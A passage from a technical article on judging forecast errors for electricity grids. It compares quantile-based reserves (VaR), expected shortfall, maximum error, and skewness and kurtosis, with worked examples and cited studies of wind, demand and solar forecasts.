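| South-east and south-west Europe | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Central Europe | 100% | none |

At 100%, the quantile is the maximum error in the record, which is one year long for all these regions. The levels depend partly on how much risk each region accepts, but also on the fact that regional imbalances partly cancel when added together, which the grid cannot always make use of. Under ACER's method, the regional centres consider this when they review the levels every year. Still, a range from 44 hours to none is wide for neighbouring grids that do the same job.

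One reply is to derive the level from costs. Dowell and colleagues describe the rule, which is to keep adding reserve until the next megawatt costs more than the shortfall it is expected to prevent. Suppose a megawatt of reserve costs €10 an hour, and each megawatt-hour that customers do not receive costs them €10,000. Another megawatt costs €10 in every hour but saves €10,000 only in the hours when the error exceeds the existing reserve. It pays for itself as long as those hours are more than 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%, of the total. The best level is therefore 99.9%. In general,

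level = 1 − (cost of reserve / cost of shortfall)

Using a high quantile of the errors also removes much of the conflict with people who judge by average cost. When costs rise in proportion to the reserve and to the shortfall, the reserve with the lowest average cost is a quantile of the errors.

The cost of a shortfall is hard to estimate because it depends on the time of day, the time of year and who loses power, and some of the harm is hard to express in money. If the true figure were €1,000 instead of €10,000, the level would drop from 99.9% to 99%. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, the reserve would fall from 309 to 233 megawatts, a modest change for a tenfold disagreement. The change can be much larger when the tail is heavy, so the choice of level matters most there. If the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the cube of that size,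 a tenfold change in that chance changes the quantile by a factor of 2.15.

When nobody can settle the costs, an analyst can report several quantiles, say 95%, 99% and 99.9%, and let each user pick the one that suits them. The ratios between the quantiles also help show how heavy the tail is. Normal errors would give a 99.9% figure about 1.3 times the 99% figure, while a factor of 2 suggests a heavy tail. The higher quantiles rest on fewer errors, so this only works with a long enough record.

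### Errors beyond the margin

A more serious objection is that a quantile does not depend on how large the errors beyond it are. Suppose the errors exceed a 99.9% reserve of 800 megawatts in eight hours. Errors of 810 megawatts would be a nuisance for the operator and errors of 3,000 might cause a blackout, but the error VaR is 800 in both cases. In the earlier example, Model C's rare failures all lay beyond the 99% quantile, so their size did not affect it. ECMWF's score has the same limitation, because a CRPS of 5.1 K counts as much as one of 15 K.

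Defenders of the quantile can argue that some users need to know only how often a shortfall occurs, because it does them the same damage whether it is 10 megawatts or 2,000. That may be true of a machine that trips at a fixed limit, but it describes a grid poorly, because a larger shortfall means disconnecting more customers.

The EU rules deal with part of the problem by setting a floor. Whatever the 99% quantile is, the reserve must at least cover the largest imbalance that a single failure could cause, such as the sudden loss of the biggest power station or cable. If a 1,400-megawatt station fails once a year and takes two hours to replace, the shortfall lasts for 0.02% of the year, which is too short for either a 99% or a 99.9% quantile to reflect. For a region made up of more than two areas, ACER's method raises the floor to the loss of the two largest units at once. A floor works well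 for failures that engineers can list in advance, but it helps less with forecast errors, which can't be listed this way.

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues instead add a second number, the average amount by which errors exceed the reserve, counting every hour in which the reserve suffices as zero. It can be calculated as

(ES − VaR) × (1 − p)

where p is the level. For the twenty daily errors at the start, the 90% figures were 19 and 9, so the uncovered amount is 10 × 0.1, or 1 megawatt per day on average. An operator can set a ceiling for this number as well as for the frequency of shortfalls.

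Their comparison with the normal distribution shows why the second number is useful. Reserves based on normal errors tended to cover slightly more than the required 90% of hours, so they would have passed a coverage check. Yet in most zones, and in both directions, the normal distribution understated the uncovered amount, often substantially. This combination is typical of heavy tails. A few huge errors inflate the standard deviation, which makes the 90% range too wide, but the fitted curve still gives too little probability to errors far outside that range. Expected shortfall is the more general remedy for users who care about the size of the uncovered amount.

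### Adding up the parts

Quantiles also cause problems when an organisation has several parts. Suppose two areas have independent, normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. Each area needs 233 megawatts of reserves to cover 99% of hours, or 465 in total. But the errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 141 megawatts and a 99% quantile of 329. If the areas can share reserves, sizing each area's reserves separately would waste 136 megawatts.

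Adding the areas' VaRs can also underestimate the reserve they need together, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose each area has no error in 99.2% of hours and a shortfall of 500 megawatts in the other 0.8%. Each area's 99% error VaR is zero, which suggests that it needs no reserve. If the shortfalls are independent, at least one area has a shortfall in 1.6% of hours (1 − 0.992²), so the 99% error VaR of the two together is 500 megawatts.

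The practical answer is to add up the errors before taking the quantile, as ACER's method does for each region. It adds the areas' imbalances in every quarter of an hour, letting surpluses cancel shortages, and takes the quantile of the totals. The regional requirement is the larger of this quantile and the floor for sudden failures. The regional centre then compares the requirement with the total reserves the areas plan to hold. If the areas plan to hold too little, the centre recommends that they rely less on each other's reserves or hold more themselves. If they plan to hold more than the region needs, it recommends looking for ways to share.

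Adding the errors first requires that they were recorded at the same times. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume how the parts are related. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues estimate separate distributions for demand, wind and solar errors and combine them as if they were independent. In their data, the correlations were close to zero, at most 0.09 in absolute value. Dowell and colleagues argue instead that demand and renewable output cannot be independent because both depend on the weather.

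The low correlations describe all hours together, so errors that are unrelated on most days could still become large together in a storm. The data were also simulated, so they may not reproduce days when that happens. An operator can avoid assuming that the three errors are independent by recording the error in net load directly, which already reflects any connection between them. However, the operator can then no longer match each source's errors to its own conditions, such as wind errors to the forecast wind level.

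## The case for looking beyond the quantile: expected shortfall and maximum error

Expected shortfall avoids two problems with quantiles. It rises when the errors beyond the margin get larger, and adding up the figures for several areas never understates the figure for all of them together. In the earlier example, two areas each have a 500-megawatt shortfall in 0.8% of hours. The worst 1% of each area's hours includes that 0.8% and another 0.2% with no shortfall, so the average is 400 megawatts. When the two areas are combined, the worst 1% is almost all hours in which one area falls short, plus the 0.0064% of hours in which both do. The average is then 503 megawatts, which is less than the 800 obtained by adding the two areas' figures.

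| | Each area | Sum of the two | Both areas together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error VaR, 99% | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 400 | 800 | 503 |

Pooling raises the requirement by 500 megawatts under VaR but lowers it from 800 to 503 megawatts under expected shortfall.

### Coherent measures

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and calls a measure with all four "coherent". In the table, R is the measure, and X and Y are shortfalls, where larger values are worse.

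| Property | Formula | Meaning for a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if X ≤ Y in every case, R(X) ≤ R(Y) | smaller shortfalls never need more reserve |
| Translation | R(X + k) = R(X) + k | 10 megawatts more shortfall in every hour needs 10 more in reserve |
| Homogeneity | R(aX) = a × R(X) for a > 0 | doubling every shortfall doubles the reserve |
| Subadditivity | R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y) | two areas together never need more than the sum of their reserves |

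VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth, subadditivity. Expected shortfall has all four. An area's 99% expected shortfall is the highest average error over any 1% of its hours. In the 1% of hours that are worst for two areas combined, the average total error is the sum of the two areas' averages. Those hours may not be the worst for either area alone, so each average is at most that area's own expected shortfall. The combined expected shortfall therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two.

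Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, showed that the property also holds for finite samples, provided expected shortfall is calculated properly. The common shortcut of averaging every error at or above the VaR can break it. In the two-area example, the shortcut gives 4 megawatts for each area, because the VaR is zero and so the average includes every hour, but 502 megawatts for both together.

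Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, question whether subadditivity is a good reason to give up VaR. They note that one textbook example of the failure disappears at levels above 98%. They also suggest that merging two firms can create extra risk, citing Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch. The first point has some force here too, since VaR fails in the two-area example only at levels between 98.4% and 99.2%. But an analyst seldom knows in advance where the bad range lies, and shortfalls in 0.08% of hours would cause the same failure at 99.9%. The merger argument applies less well to forecast errors, because a merger can change what the firms do, while adding up two areas' recorded errors doesn't change the errors.

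### From 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall

Bank regulators switched from VaR to expected shortfall mainly because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the quantile. The capital that banks held against trading losses had proved too small in the financial crisis. The Basel Committee, which sets international capital standards, blamed this partly on VaR's inability to capture "tail risk" (*Fundamental review of the trading book*, 2013). It proposed replacing the 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall, which it expected to capture a broadly similar level of risk.

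For normal errors the two are almost identical. The 99% quantile of a normal distribution lies 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The expected shortfall is

ES = φ(z) / (1 − p)

where φ is the height of the normal curve and z is the quantile at level p. At 97.5%, z is 1.960, φ(z) is 0.0584, and the result is 2.338. With a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, that makes a reserve of 234 megawatts instead of 233.

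When the tail is heavy, the 97.5% expected shortfall is larger than the 99% VaR. For a tail index of κ, the ratio of the first to the second is κ / (κ − 1) × 0.4^(1/κ), which is 1.11 for κ = 3 and 1.26 for κ = 2. The new rule therefore barely changes the requirement where errors are normally distributed, but raises it where rare errors are very large.

The Basel Committee also said that a 97.5% expected shortfall would give more stable results and often be less sensitive to extreme outliers. The second claim is doubtful if the comparison is with 99% VaR. With 250 daily losses, the 99% VaR is the third largest, so doubling the largest leaves it unchanged. The 97.5% expected shortfall averages the worst 6.25 days, so it would rise by 16% of the original largest loss. The claim makes more sense as a reason to prefer a 97.5% expected shortfall to a 99% one, which would average only the worst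 2.5 days.

The Basel Committee's final standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own models. The Committee's *Internal models approach* also sets which data go into the calculation. A bank must base the figure on the most severe 12 months for its portfolio, searching back to at least 2007. This addresses a separate weakness of the old system, which measured risk in current conditions and so left banks short of capital when the crisis began. Forecasters have the same problem, since the expected shortfall and VaR of a demand model's errors over a mild year will both be too small for a harsh winter.

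### A tail average can also hide a failure

Expected shortfall is still an average, so a larger failure can go unnoticed if it is also rarer. Models B and C had nearly the same 99% expected shortfall, although C's failures were twice as large. Kou and Peng show this with a series of loss distributions in which the largest loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks just enough to keep expected shortfall constant.

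They propose median shortfall instead, which is the median of the worst share of losses. The median of the worst 1% is the 99.5% VaR, so median shortfall is a quantile at a higher level. They argue that it is less sensitive than expected shortfall to the choice of statistical model. To test this, they fitted two models to daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2012, one with normal shocks and one with heavy-tailed shocks. They then used each model to forecast the next day's risk on a $1 million portfolio. At the 97.5% level, switching to the heavy-tailed model raised expected shortfall by $2,104, from $20,586 to $22,690. Median shortfall rose by $1,111, from $19,715 to $20,826.

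This shows that expected shortfall is more sensitive to the assumed tail. That sensitivity is partly a defect, but if the tail really is heavy, a user who cares about the size of the worst losses would want the figure to go up. Median shortfall can also miss a failure completely. Model C's failures make up exactly half of its worst 1%, yet the median of that 1%, which is its 99.5% VaR, is only 0.75.

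### Expected shortfall as the lowest cost

Calculating expected shortfall seems to require finding the VaR first and averaging afterwards. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to do both at once:

ES = the minimum over c of [ c + Σ max(a − c, 0) / ((1 − p)n) ]

Here a is the size of each error, n is the number of errors, and c is a trial value that can be any number. For the twenty daily errors at the start, with p at 90%, (1 − p)n is 2. A c of 5 gives 5 + 36/2 = 23, and a c of 15 gives 15 + 11/2 = 20.5. The lowest possible result is 19, which is the expected shortfall. Every c from 9 to 12 gives this result, and the lowest of these values, 9, is the error VaR.

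The method works because raising c by 1 adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 0.5 from the second for each error still above c. Raising c therefore lowers the total while more than two errors lie above c, and increases it once fewer than two do.

In practice, c in the formula can be a reserve with the same costs as before, €10 per megawatt each hour and €10,000 per megawatt-hour of shortfall, which made 99.9% the best level. The lowest possible average cost is then €10 times the 99.9% expected shortfall of the signed errors. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, this is €3,367 an hour, of which €3,090 pays for the reserve and €277 is the average cost of shortfalls. An operator with these costs should use the error VaR to size the reserve but expected shortfall to choose between two forecasting models, because a model with a slightly higher VaR can be cheaper if its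 errors beyond the reserve are much smaller.

### Training a load forecast on its worst cases

The formula is also useful for training a forecasting model, because c can be adjusted along with the model's parameters to lower the loss, without calculating the VaR separately at every training step. Cao and Xu (2026), in *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning and Risk-Triggered Re-Optimization*, used this for electricity demand on a microgrid, a small local network with its own wind, solar and battery. Their neural network forecast the next day's demand in 96 periods of 15 minutes. For each period it produced several quantiles, which set the range of demand that the microgrid's schedule had to withstand.

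They scored the quantiles with the pinball loss, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the true quantile. For a 95% quantile, it charges 0.95 for each kilowatt by which demand exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each kilowatt by which it falls short. Averaging this over all steps and quantiles gives one loss, L, per training sample. The forecasting part of the training loss was

0.5 × average of L + 0.5 × [ c + Σ max(L − c, 0) / (0.05n) ]

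where n is the number of samples in the batch. The second half is the 95% expected shortfall of the sample losses. A sample with a loss above c has 21 times the weight of one below it, because it counts with 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5 instead of 0.5. Cao and Xu added a further term for the extra operating cost that a forecast causes.

One of the comparison models had the same network and cost term but no expected shortfall term, so the difference between the two models should come from that term. The table shows average daily costs on the smaller of two simulated grids.

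| | Without the term | With the term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, typical day (kW) | 281.6 | 267.3 | −5.1% |
| RMSE, extreme day (kW) | 398.7 | 378.7 | −5.0% |
| Pinball loss, typical day (kW) | 60.7 | 57.7 | −5.0% |
| Pinball loss, extreme day (kW) | 72.9 | 67.5 | −7.3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, typical day | 95% | 100% | |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, extreme day | 94% | 99% | |
| Operating cost, all test days | $3,806 | $3,697 | −2.8% |
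| CVaR of operating cost, 90% | $4,036 | $3,904 | −3.3% |

Everything improved except coverage, which moved further from its 90% target. Cao and Xu consider this acceptable because intervals that are too narrow harm a schedule more than intervals that are too wide. They also point out that wider intervals alone can't explain the lower RMSE and pinball loss. This argument is fair for the forecasts but weaker for the costs, because wide intervals make the schedule more cautious, and some of the saving may come from that caution. Widening the comparison model's intervals to the same coverage would have shown whether it does.

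It is also unclear how much the method helped with the tail in particular. RMSE fell by the same 5% on the typical and the extreme day, and the cost saving was between 2.6% and 3.0% on both kinds of day and both grids. Only the pinball loss improved noticeably more on the extreme day. The study doesn't report the VaR, expected shortfall or maximum of the forecast errors, and its accuracy figures come from one day of each kind. The network trained on only the 14 days before each forecast, which can't contain many independent examples of a bad day. The results are encouraging for this kind of training, but they don't show that it makes the worst errors smaller.

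In their work on grid inertia, Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained forecasts on a similar mix, with operating cost in place of the pinball loss. They note that when all the weight is on CVaR and its level approaches 100%, training minimises the cost of the worst case in the training set. Expected shortfall therefore ranges from the plain average at a level of 0% to the maximum as the level approaches 100%.

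### The case for the maximum error

Some systems can't survive a single large failure. If a reservoir overtops its dam because the inflow forecast was too low, good forecasts on other days don't make up for it. The maximum error suits such cases because it isn't averaged with smaller errors. It separated Model C from Model B when expected shortfall could not. It also doesn't require the analyst to choose a quantile level such as 99%, 99.9% or 99.99%, a choice on which neighbouring European grids differ widely. And it is coherent, since the largest shortfall in a total can't exceed the sum of the largest shortfalls in its two parts.

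Regulators use a related idea where data are scarce. If a risk has too few price observations to model, a bank must propose a stress scenario, and if the supervisor rejects it, the Basel Committee requires the bank to use the maximum possible loss. That differs from the largest loss on record. A wind farm's largest possible under-forecast is its full capacity, whatever the model, so this limit can help to size a reserve but can't rank models. Ranking models by maximum error requires using the largest error in a test sample, which has serious defects as a measure.

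The maximum error also ignores how errors build up. Ten moderate under-forecasts in a row can drain a battery. Maximum drawdown, the largest cumulative fall from a peak, comes closer to measuring this effect.

### The maximum grows with the test

Adding cases to a test can raise the maximum error but never lower it. Suppose two equally good models have independent errors from the same distribution, and one is tested on 1,000 cases and the other on 10,000. The largest of all 11,000 errors is equally likely to be any of them, so the model with the longer test has a 10/11 chance, or 91%, of having the larger maximum. By the same reasoning, a reserve equal to last year's largest error has a 50% chance of being too small at least once in the coming year.

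How fast the maximum grows depends on the tail. Take first an exponential distribution with mean m, in which the chance of an error larger than x is e^(−x/m). The smallest of n such errors is m/n on average. An exponential distribution has no memory, so beyond that point the remaining n − 1 errors behave like a fresh sample, and the average gap to the next one is m/(n − 1). Adding up all the gaps gives

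expected maximum = m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ m × (ln n + 0.58)

Each tenfold increase in the test therefore adds the same amount, 2.3m.

In a power-law tail, the chance of an error larger than x is (x/b)^(−κ), where b is the smallest possible error. The size that one error in n exceeds is b × n^(1/κ), and the expected maximum is a fixed multiple of it:

expected maximum ≈ Γ(1 − 1/κ) × b × n^(1/κ)

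Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For κ = 3 the multiple is 1.35, and each tenfold increase in the size of the test multiplies the expected maximum by 2.15. If κ is 1 or less, the expected maximum is infinite. The table compares the two distributions when both have an average error of 10 megawatts and κ is 3.

| Number of errors | Expected maximum, exponential (MW) | Expected maximum, power law (MW) |
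|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 194 |
| 100,000 | 121 | 419 |

The model with the power-law tail will usually look better after 100 cases and much worse after 10,000, so a short test can favour the more dangerous model. Extreme value theory builds on laws for how the largest error grows with the number of cases, and uses them to estimate errors larger than any in the record.

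A longer test doesn't make the maximum more precise either. In the exponential case, its standard deviation stays at about 13 megawatts however many errors there are. With the power law, the standard deviation stays at about two-thirds of the expected maximum, so both grow at the same rate. The MAE, in contrast, becomes more precise as errors accumulate.

### One faulty reading

A single bad record can also determine the maximum. Suppose a meter adds a zero and reports 10,000 megawatts when both demand and the forecast were 1,000. Over a year of hourly forecasts, this false error of 9,000 megawatts raises the MAE by about 1 megawatt and would raise an RMSE of 20 to 98. The 99% expected shortfall rises by roughly 100 megawatts, because the false error is one of about 88 in the average. The 99% error VaR shifts by at most one place in the sorted list, which usually changes it very little. The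 maximum becomes 9,000, however accurate the forecasts were in the other 8,759 hours.

Deleting outliers automatically would be a poor solution, since the largest genuine error is the very thing the maximum should capture.

### Making the maximum usable

The simplest way to compare maximum errors fairly is to test all models on the same cases. The maximum still depends on the length of the test, but that length is the same for every model, and a storm or a faulty reading affects all of them. When one model has a longer record, the analyst can split it into blocks as long as the shorter record and average the maxima of the blocks. For example, a record of 10,000 errors can be split into ten blocks for comparison with a record of 1,000. Each block should consist of consecutive hours, because errors in neighbouring hours are often related. The blocks should also come from comparable seasons,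 because a summer block is a poor guide to errors in winter.

Another option is to average the k largest errors, which gives a steadier figure than the maximum. With 1,000 exponentially distributed errors averaging 10 megawatts, the standard deviation is 12.8 megawatts for the maximum and 4.4 for the mean of the ten largest. If k stays fixed at ten, this mean still grows with the number of errors in the test, from 56 megawatts with 1,000 to 79 with 10,000. If k rises in proportion, to 100, the mean stays at 56. The mean of the largest 1% is the 99% expected shortfall, so a user who modifies the maximum in this way ends up with expected shortfall and still has to choose a level.

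The maximum error has a date and time, so an analyst can look up the worst hour, and the next nine, and find out what happened in each. If a meter failed, the record needs correcting for every model. If a power station tripped, the error may belong in the reserve calculation but not in a judgement of the demand forecast. If the model missed a cold front that its inputs showed clearly, the failure is genuine and may well recur. Such a review can produce results like ECMWF's finding that many of its large temperature errors occur in cold, stable air, which gives developers something specific to fix.

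## The case for describing the shape: skewness and kurtosis

Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the error distribution, which measures of size leave out. Skewness shows on which side the large errors tend to fall, because cubing a deviation keeps its sign. Kurtosis shows how much rare errors dominate. Planners often assume without checking that errors are normal, and the two measures together test this assumption, since a normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

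### Wind and demand forecasts

Two studies from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory measured these numbers for forecasts in everyday use. *Wind Power Forecasting Error Distributions* (Hodge, Lew and colleagues, 2012) covers wind forecasts from seven countries. *Short-Term Load Forecasting Error Distributions and Implications for Renewable Integration Studies* (Hodge, Lew and Milligan, 2013) examines demand forecasts in California and New York. Both studies define the error as forecast minus outcome and report excess kurtosis, so the table reverses their skewness signs and adds 3 to their kurtosis. The wind standard deviations are percentages of installed capacity.

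| Forecast | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, day ahead: Texas | 11.9% | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| Ireland | 8.3% | −0.31 | 6.0 |
| Finland | 7.5% | 0.07 | 6.1 |
| Sweden | 6.0% | 0.73 | 3.8 |
| Denmark | 5.3% | −0.14 | 5.4 |
| Spain | 5.1% | −0.39 | 6.0 |
| Germany | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.6 |
| Wind, hour ahead: Spain | 1.3% | 1.66 | 23.2 |
| Germany | 1.2% | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| One plant in Colorado | 8% | 0.01 | 20.6 |
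| Demand: California, day ahead | 851 MW | −0.44 | 3.9 |
| California, two days ahead | 880 MW | −0.03 | 4.5 |
| New York, day ahead | 665 MW | −0.38 | 6.8 |

Kurtosis is above 3 in every row. This matters because, according to the demand study, a grid operator who assumes normal errors will expect too few very large ones, start too few power stations the day before, and then have to call on expensive fast-starting ones. Solar power has the same problem. In *Parametric Probabilistic Forecasting of Solar Power With Fat-Tailed Distributions and Deep Neural Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found fat tails with all four forecasting methods they examined.

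The sign of the skewness varies from country to country. In Sweden the longer tail consists of under-forecasts, when there was more wind power than expected, so a normal curve understates the chance of large surpluses and overstates the chance of large shortages. In Spain's day-ahead forecasts the longer tail is on the shortage side. New York's demand forecasts have negative skewness, so the longer tail consists of forecasts that were too high, although an operator who looked only at the average error would have expected the opposite because the forecasts were too low by 447 megawatts on average.

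A common test of normality, the Jarque–Bera test, combines the two numbers. With S for skewness, K for kurtosis and n for the number of errors, it computes

JB = n/6 × [S² + (K − 3)²/4]

If the errors are independent and normal, the result exceeds 6 only about 5% of the time. California's day-ahead errors have one of the milder shapes in the table, but just 100 independent errors with that shape would give 6.8.

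A high kurtosis doesn't show what caused the extreme errors. At the Colorado plant the largest errors were about 80% of capacity, and Hodge and colleagues think that operators had probably ordered the plant to cut its output. If so, the wind forecast may have been fine. Kurtosis was useful for detecting the extreme errors, but someone still had to examine the hours when they occurred to find the cause.

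Pooling can also raise kurtosis. In the earlier example of calm and windy hours, the errors are normally distributed within each kind of hour, but the kurtosis of all hours together is 4.9. The Irish wind data mix forecasts made between 6 and 144 hours ahead, so some of their kurtosis may come from combining easy forecasts with hard ones. Calculating kurtosis separately for each horizon would show how much.

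### From shape to a quantile

An operator can't hold a kurtosis of 6.8 in reserve. The Cornish–Fisher expansion turns the shape into a quantile by correcting the normal one:

w = z + (z² − 1)S/6 + (z³ − 3z)(K − 3)/24 − (2z³ − 5z)S²/36

Here z is the normal quantile (2.326 at 99%), and the estimate is the mean plus w standard deviations. Gabrielsen, Zagaglia and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting Value-at-Risk with Time-Varying Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis*, used an expansion of this kind to forecast the VaR of five stock indices, updating skewness and kurtosis daily. The formula printed in their paper differs from the standard one, so it needs checking before use.

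For New York's demand errors, the 99% calculation is

w = 2.326 − 0.279 + 0.888 − 0.054 = 2.881

The negative skewness lowers the estimate of the 99% quantile a little, and the high kurtosis raises it by much more. With a mean of 447 megawatts and a standard deviation of 665, the estimate is about 2,360 megawatts, against 1,990 for a normal distribution. For over-forecasts, it is 1,840 megawatts, against 1,100 for a normal distribution.

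These are only approximations. Hodge and colleagues also fitted a hyperbolic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, to the same errors. Its parameters imply quantiles of roughly 2,200 megawatts for under-forecasts and 1,300 for over-forecasts. Both methods give larger figures than the normal distribution does, but their figures for over-forecasts differ by about 500 megawatts. Anyone who has the 8,760 hourly errors can simply sort them to find the quantiles. The expansion is more useful to someone who has only the published mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis.

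The formula fails for the Colorado plant, where the errors have a kurtosis of 20.6 and almost no skewness. It puts the 75% quantile 0.59 standard deviations below the mean and the 25% quantile 0.59 above it, which is impossible because a quantile can't fall as its level rises. The extreme quantiles are also inconsistent with the kurtosis. The formula puts the 99% quantile 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and the 1% quantile 6.4 below it, so the 2% of errors beyond those points would alone produce a kurtosis of at least 0.02 × 6.4⁴, or about 34, rather than the 20.6 used in the calculation.

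When skewness is zero, the quantiles stay in the right order only if kurtosis is no higher than 11. So the expansion works for mild departures from normality but fails when rare errors dominate, which is when users most need a correction. The Gram–Charlier density, a related formula for the whole distribution, has a similar defect. Gabrielsen and colleagues point out that it can give negative probabilities, and they use a modified version to avoid this.

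### Solar forecasts and sudden ramps

The best argument for using shape to judge forecasts comes from solar power. A solar plant's output can rise or fall within minutes as clouds pass. Grid operators care about these changes, called ramps, because other power stations must compensate quickly. In *A Suite of Metrics for Assessing the Performance of Solar Power Forecasting*, Zhang, Florita and colleagues (2015) tested which measures respond when ramp forecasts improve.

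*Metrics Development for Evaluating the Accuracy of Solar Power Forecasting*, a conference summary of the work, lists several kinds of metric: correlation, MAE and RMSE, the distribution and entropy of the errors, the share of ramps a forecast predicts, and the reserves the errors would require, represented by percentiles of those errors. The data were day-ahead and hour-ahead forecasts for simulated and actual solar plants.

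Zhang and colleagues then changed the forecasts artificially in three ways. They reduced the errors uniformly at times without a ramp, made the forecast size of ramps more accurate, and varied the threshold at which a change in output counts as a ramp. All the measures reflected the uniform improvement. The researchers found skewness, kurtosis and Rényi entropy specifically suitable for the two changes that involved ramps.

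Rényi entropy measures how widely the errors scatter. The analyst divides the range of errors into bins and finds the share pᵢ of errors in each bin. The entropy is

H = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

where α is a positive number other than 1 that the analyst chooses. If all errors fall into one bin, H is 0. If 98% fall into one bin and 1% into each of two others, H is 0.35 for α = 0.5 but only 0.04 for α = 2, so a low α gives rare errors more weight. Entropy depends only on the shares, not on where the bins are. Moving the two rare groups from 10 megawatts to 100 would leave H unchanged, which is a serious drawback for a measure of large errors.

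The response of kurtosis is easy to reproduce. Suppose ramps occur 5% of the time and errors during them are normal with a standard deviation of 3, while all other errors have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of two different improvements.

| | Start | Ramp errors cut by 20% | Other errors cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| RMSE | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
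| Error VaR, 99% | 3.86 | 3.24 | 3.84 |
| Kurtosis | 7.7 | 5.1 | 26.1 |

Better ramp forecasts reduce the MAE by 3% and the RMSE by 6%, which could easily go unnoticed. Kurtosis falls by a third, because ramps account for most of the sum of the errors' fourth powers but little of the MAE. The 99% error VaR falls by 16%. Skewness stays at zero in this example because the errors are symmetric. It would change if forecasts missed sudden drops more often than sudden rises.

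An operator can also directly score how well a forecast predicts ramps. Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics*, the list of measures for an evaluation platform, cites Zhang and colleagues but includes none of the three shape measures. It treats each ramp as an event and counts how many ramps a forecast predicted correctly and how many it predicted that never happened.

Two more recent projects take the same approach. *SolarBench* (2026) counts a ramp as correctly predicted if the forecast passes the same threshold, has the right direction and is within 30% of the actual size. *Ultra-Short-Term Photovoltaic Ramp Forecasting via Physics-Guided Generative Sky Video Prediction* (2026) looks for ramps of at least 20% of a plant's capacity within the next 16 minutes and matches them by direction and time. These scores are much easier to act on than a kurtosis. But somebody has to define a ramp first,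 whereas kurtosis also picks up large errors that nobody thought to define.

### Better forecasts can have a higher kurtosis

The last column of the table shows the main problem with kurtosis. Halving the errors outside ramps clearly improves the forecast and leaves the large errors no worse, but kurtosis rises from 7.7 to 26.1. This happens because kurtosis measures large deviations relative to the overall spread, which has shrunk. Worse, kurtosis can fall when the forecast deteriorates. If the ordinary errors became as bad as the ramp errors, with a standard deviation of 3, kurtosis would fall to 3, the value for a normal distribution.

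In Spain's wind forecasts, for example, the standard deviation of the errors fell from 5.1% of capacity a day ahead to 1.3% an hour ahead, while kurtosis rose from 6.0 to 23.2. Errors above 10% of capacity were very rare an hour ahead, and the mean fourth power of the deviations, which kurtosis divides by the squared variance, was about 58 times smaller than a day ahead. Comparing only the kurtosis would still favor the day-ahead forecasts.

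Kurtosis alone is therefore unsuitable for ranking models, but it is informative alongside an RMSE or an error VaR. For example, a standard deviation of 1.3% and a kurtosis of 23 together indicate that the Spanish forecasts are usually very accurate but occasionally far worse.

Some researchers want a measure that gives large errors extra weight but still falls when any error shrinks. Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues (2025) found in *NICEk Metrics* that most of 70 publications on solar error metrics relied on standard measures such as RMSE and MAE. They propose a family of alternatives. One is the cube root of the mean cubed absolute error, divided by the same figure for a simple forecast that output will not change. In the ramp example, with the simple forecast held fixed, this measure falls by 11% after the first improvement and by 14% after the second. It measures the size of errors more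 than the shape of their distribution, which is an advantage for ranking models.

### One outlier can set both numbers

Sample size puts a ceiling on skewness and kurtosis. Suppose that n − 1 errors are 0 and one is 1. The mean is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. The outlier then lies √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, and each of the other errors lies 1/√(n − 1) below it. Averaging the third and fourth powers gives

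skewness = [(n − 1)^(3/2) − (n − 1)^(−1/2)] / n = (n − 2) / √(n − 1)

kurtosis = [(n − 1)² + 1/(n − 1)] / n = n − 2 + 1/(n − 1)

No sample of n errors can have higher skewness or kurtosis. The size of the outlier cancels out, so an error of 1 megawatt gives the same values as one of 1,000. The maximum skewness is 4.1 with 20 errors and 9.8 with 100, and the maximum kurtosis is 18.1 with 20 errors and 98 with 100.

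Short tests can therefore give very inaccurate estimates of kurtosis. Model C, which had failures of 50.37 megawatts in 0.5% of cases, has a true kurtosis of 183, which a sample of 100 can't reach. Such a sample has a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case its kurtosis is about 1, lower than for normal errors. It has a 30% chance of containing exactly one failure, which makes the kurtosis about 94. An analyst would conclude either that the model has no tail or that it has an extreme one, depending on a single case.

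Some error distributions have no finite skewness or kurtosis to estimate. In a power-law tail, skewness is finite only if the tail index is above 3, and kurtosis only if it is above 4. With an index of 3, the sample kurtosis typically grows by a factor of about 2.15 for every tenfold increase in the number of errors. Two models with equally heavy tails will then appear to differ if one has a longer record.

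*Wind power forecasting error distributions over multiple timescales* (2011) proposes an even more extreme distribution for wind errors, the Cauchy, which has neither a mean nor a finite variance. Since a wind farm's capacity limits its errors, the Cauchy can only be an approximation. But if it fits well over most of the range, the sample kurtosis will depend mainly on the few errors near that limit.

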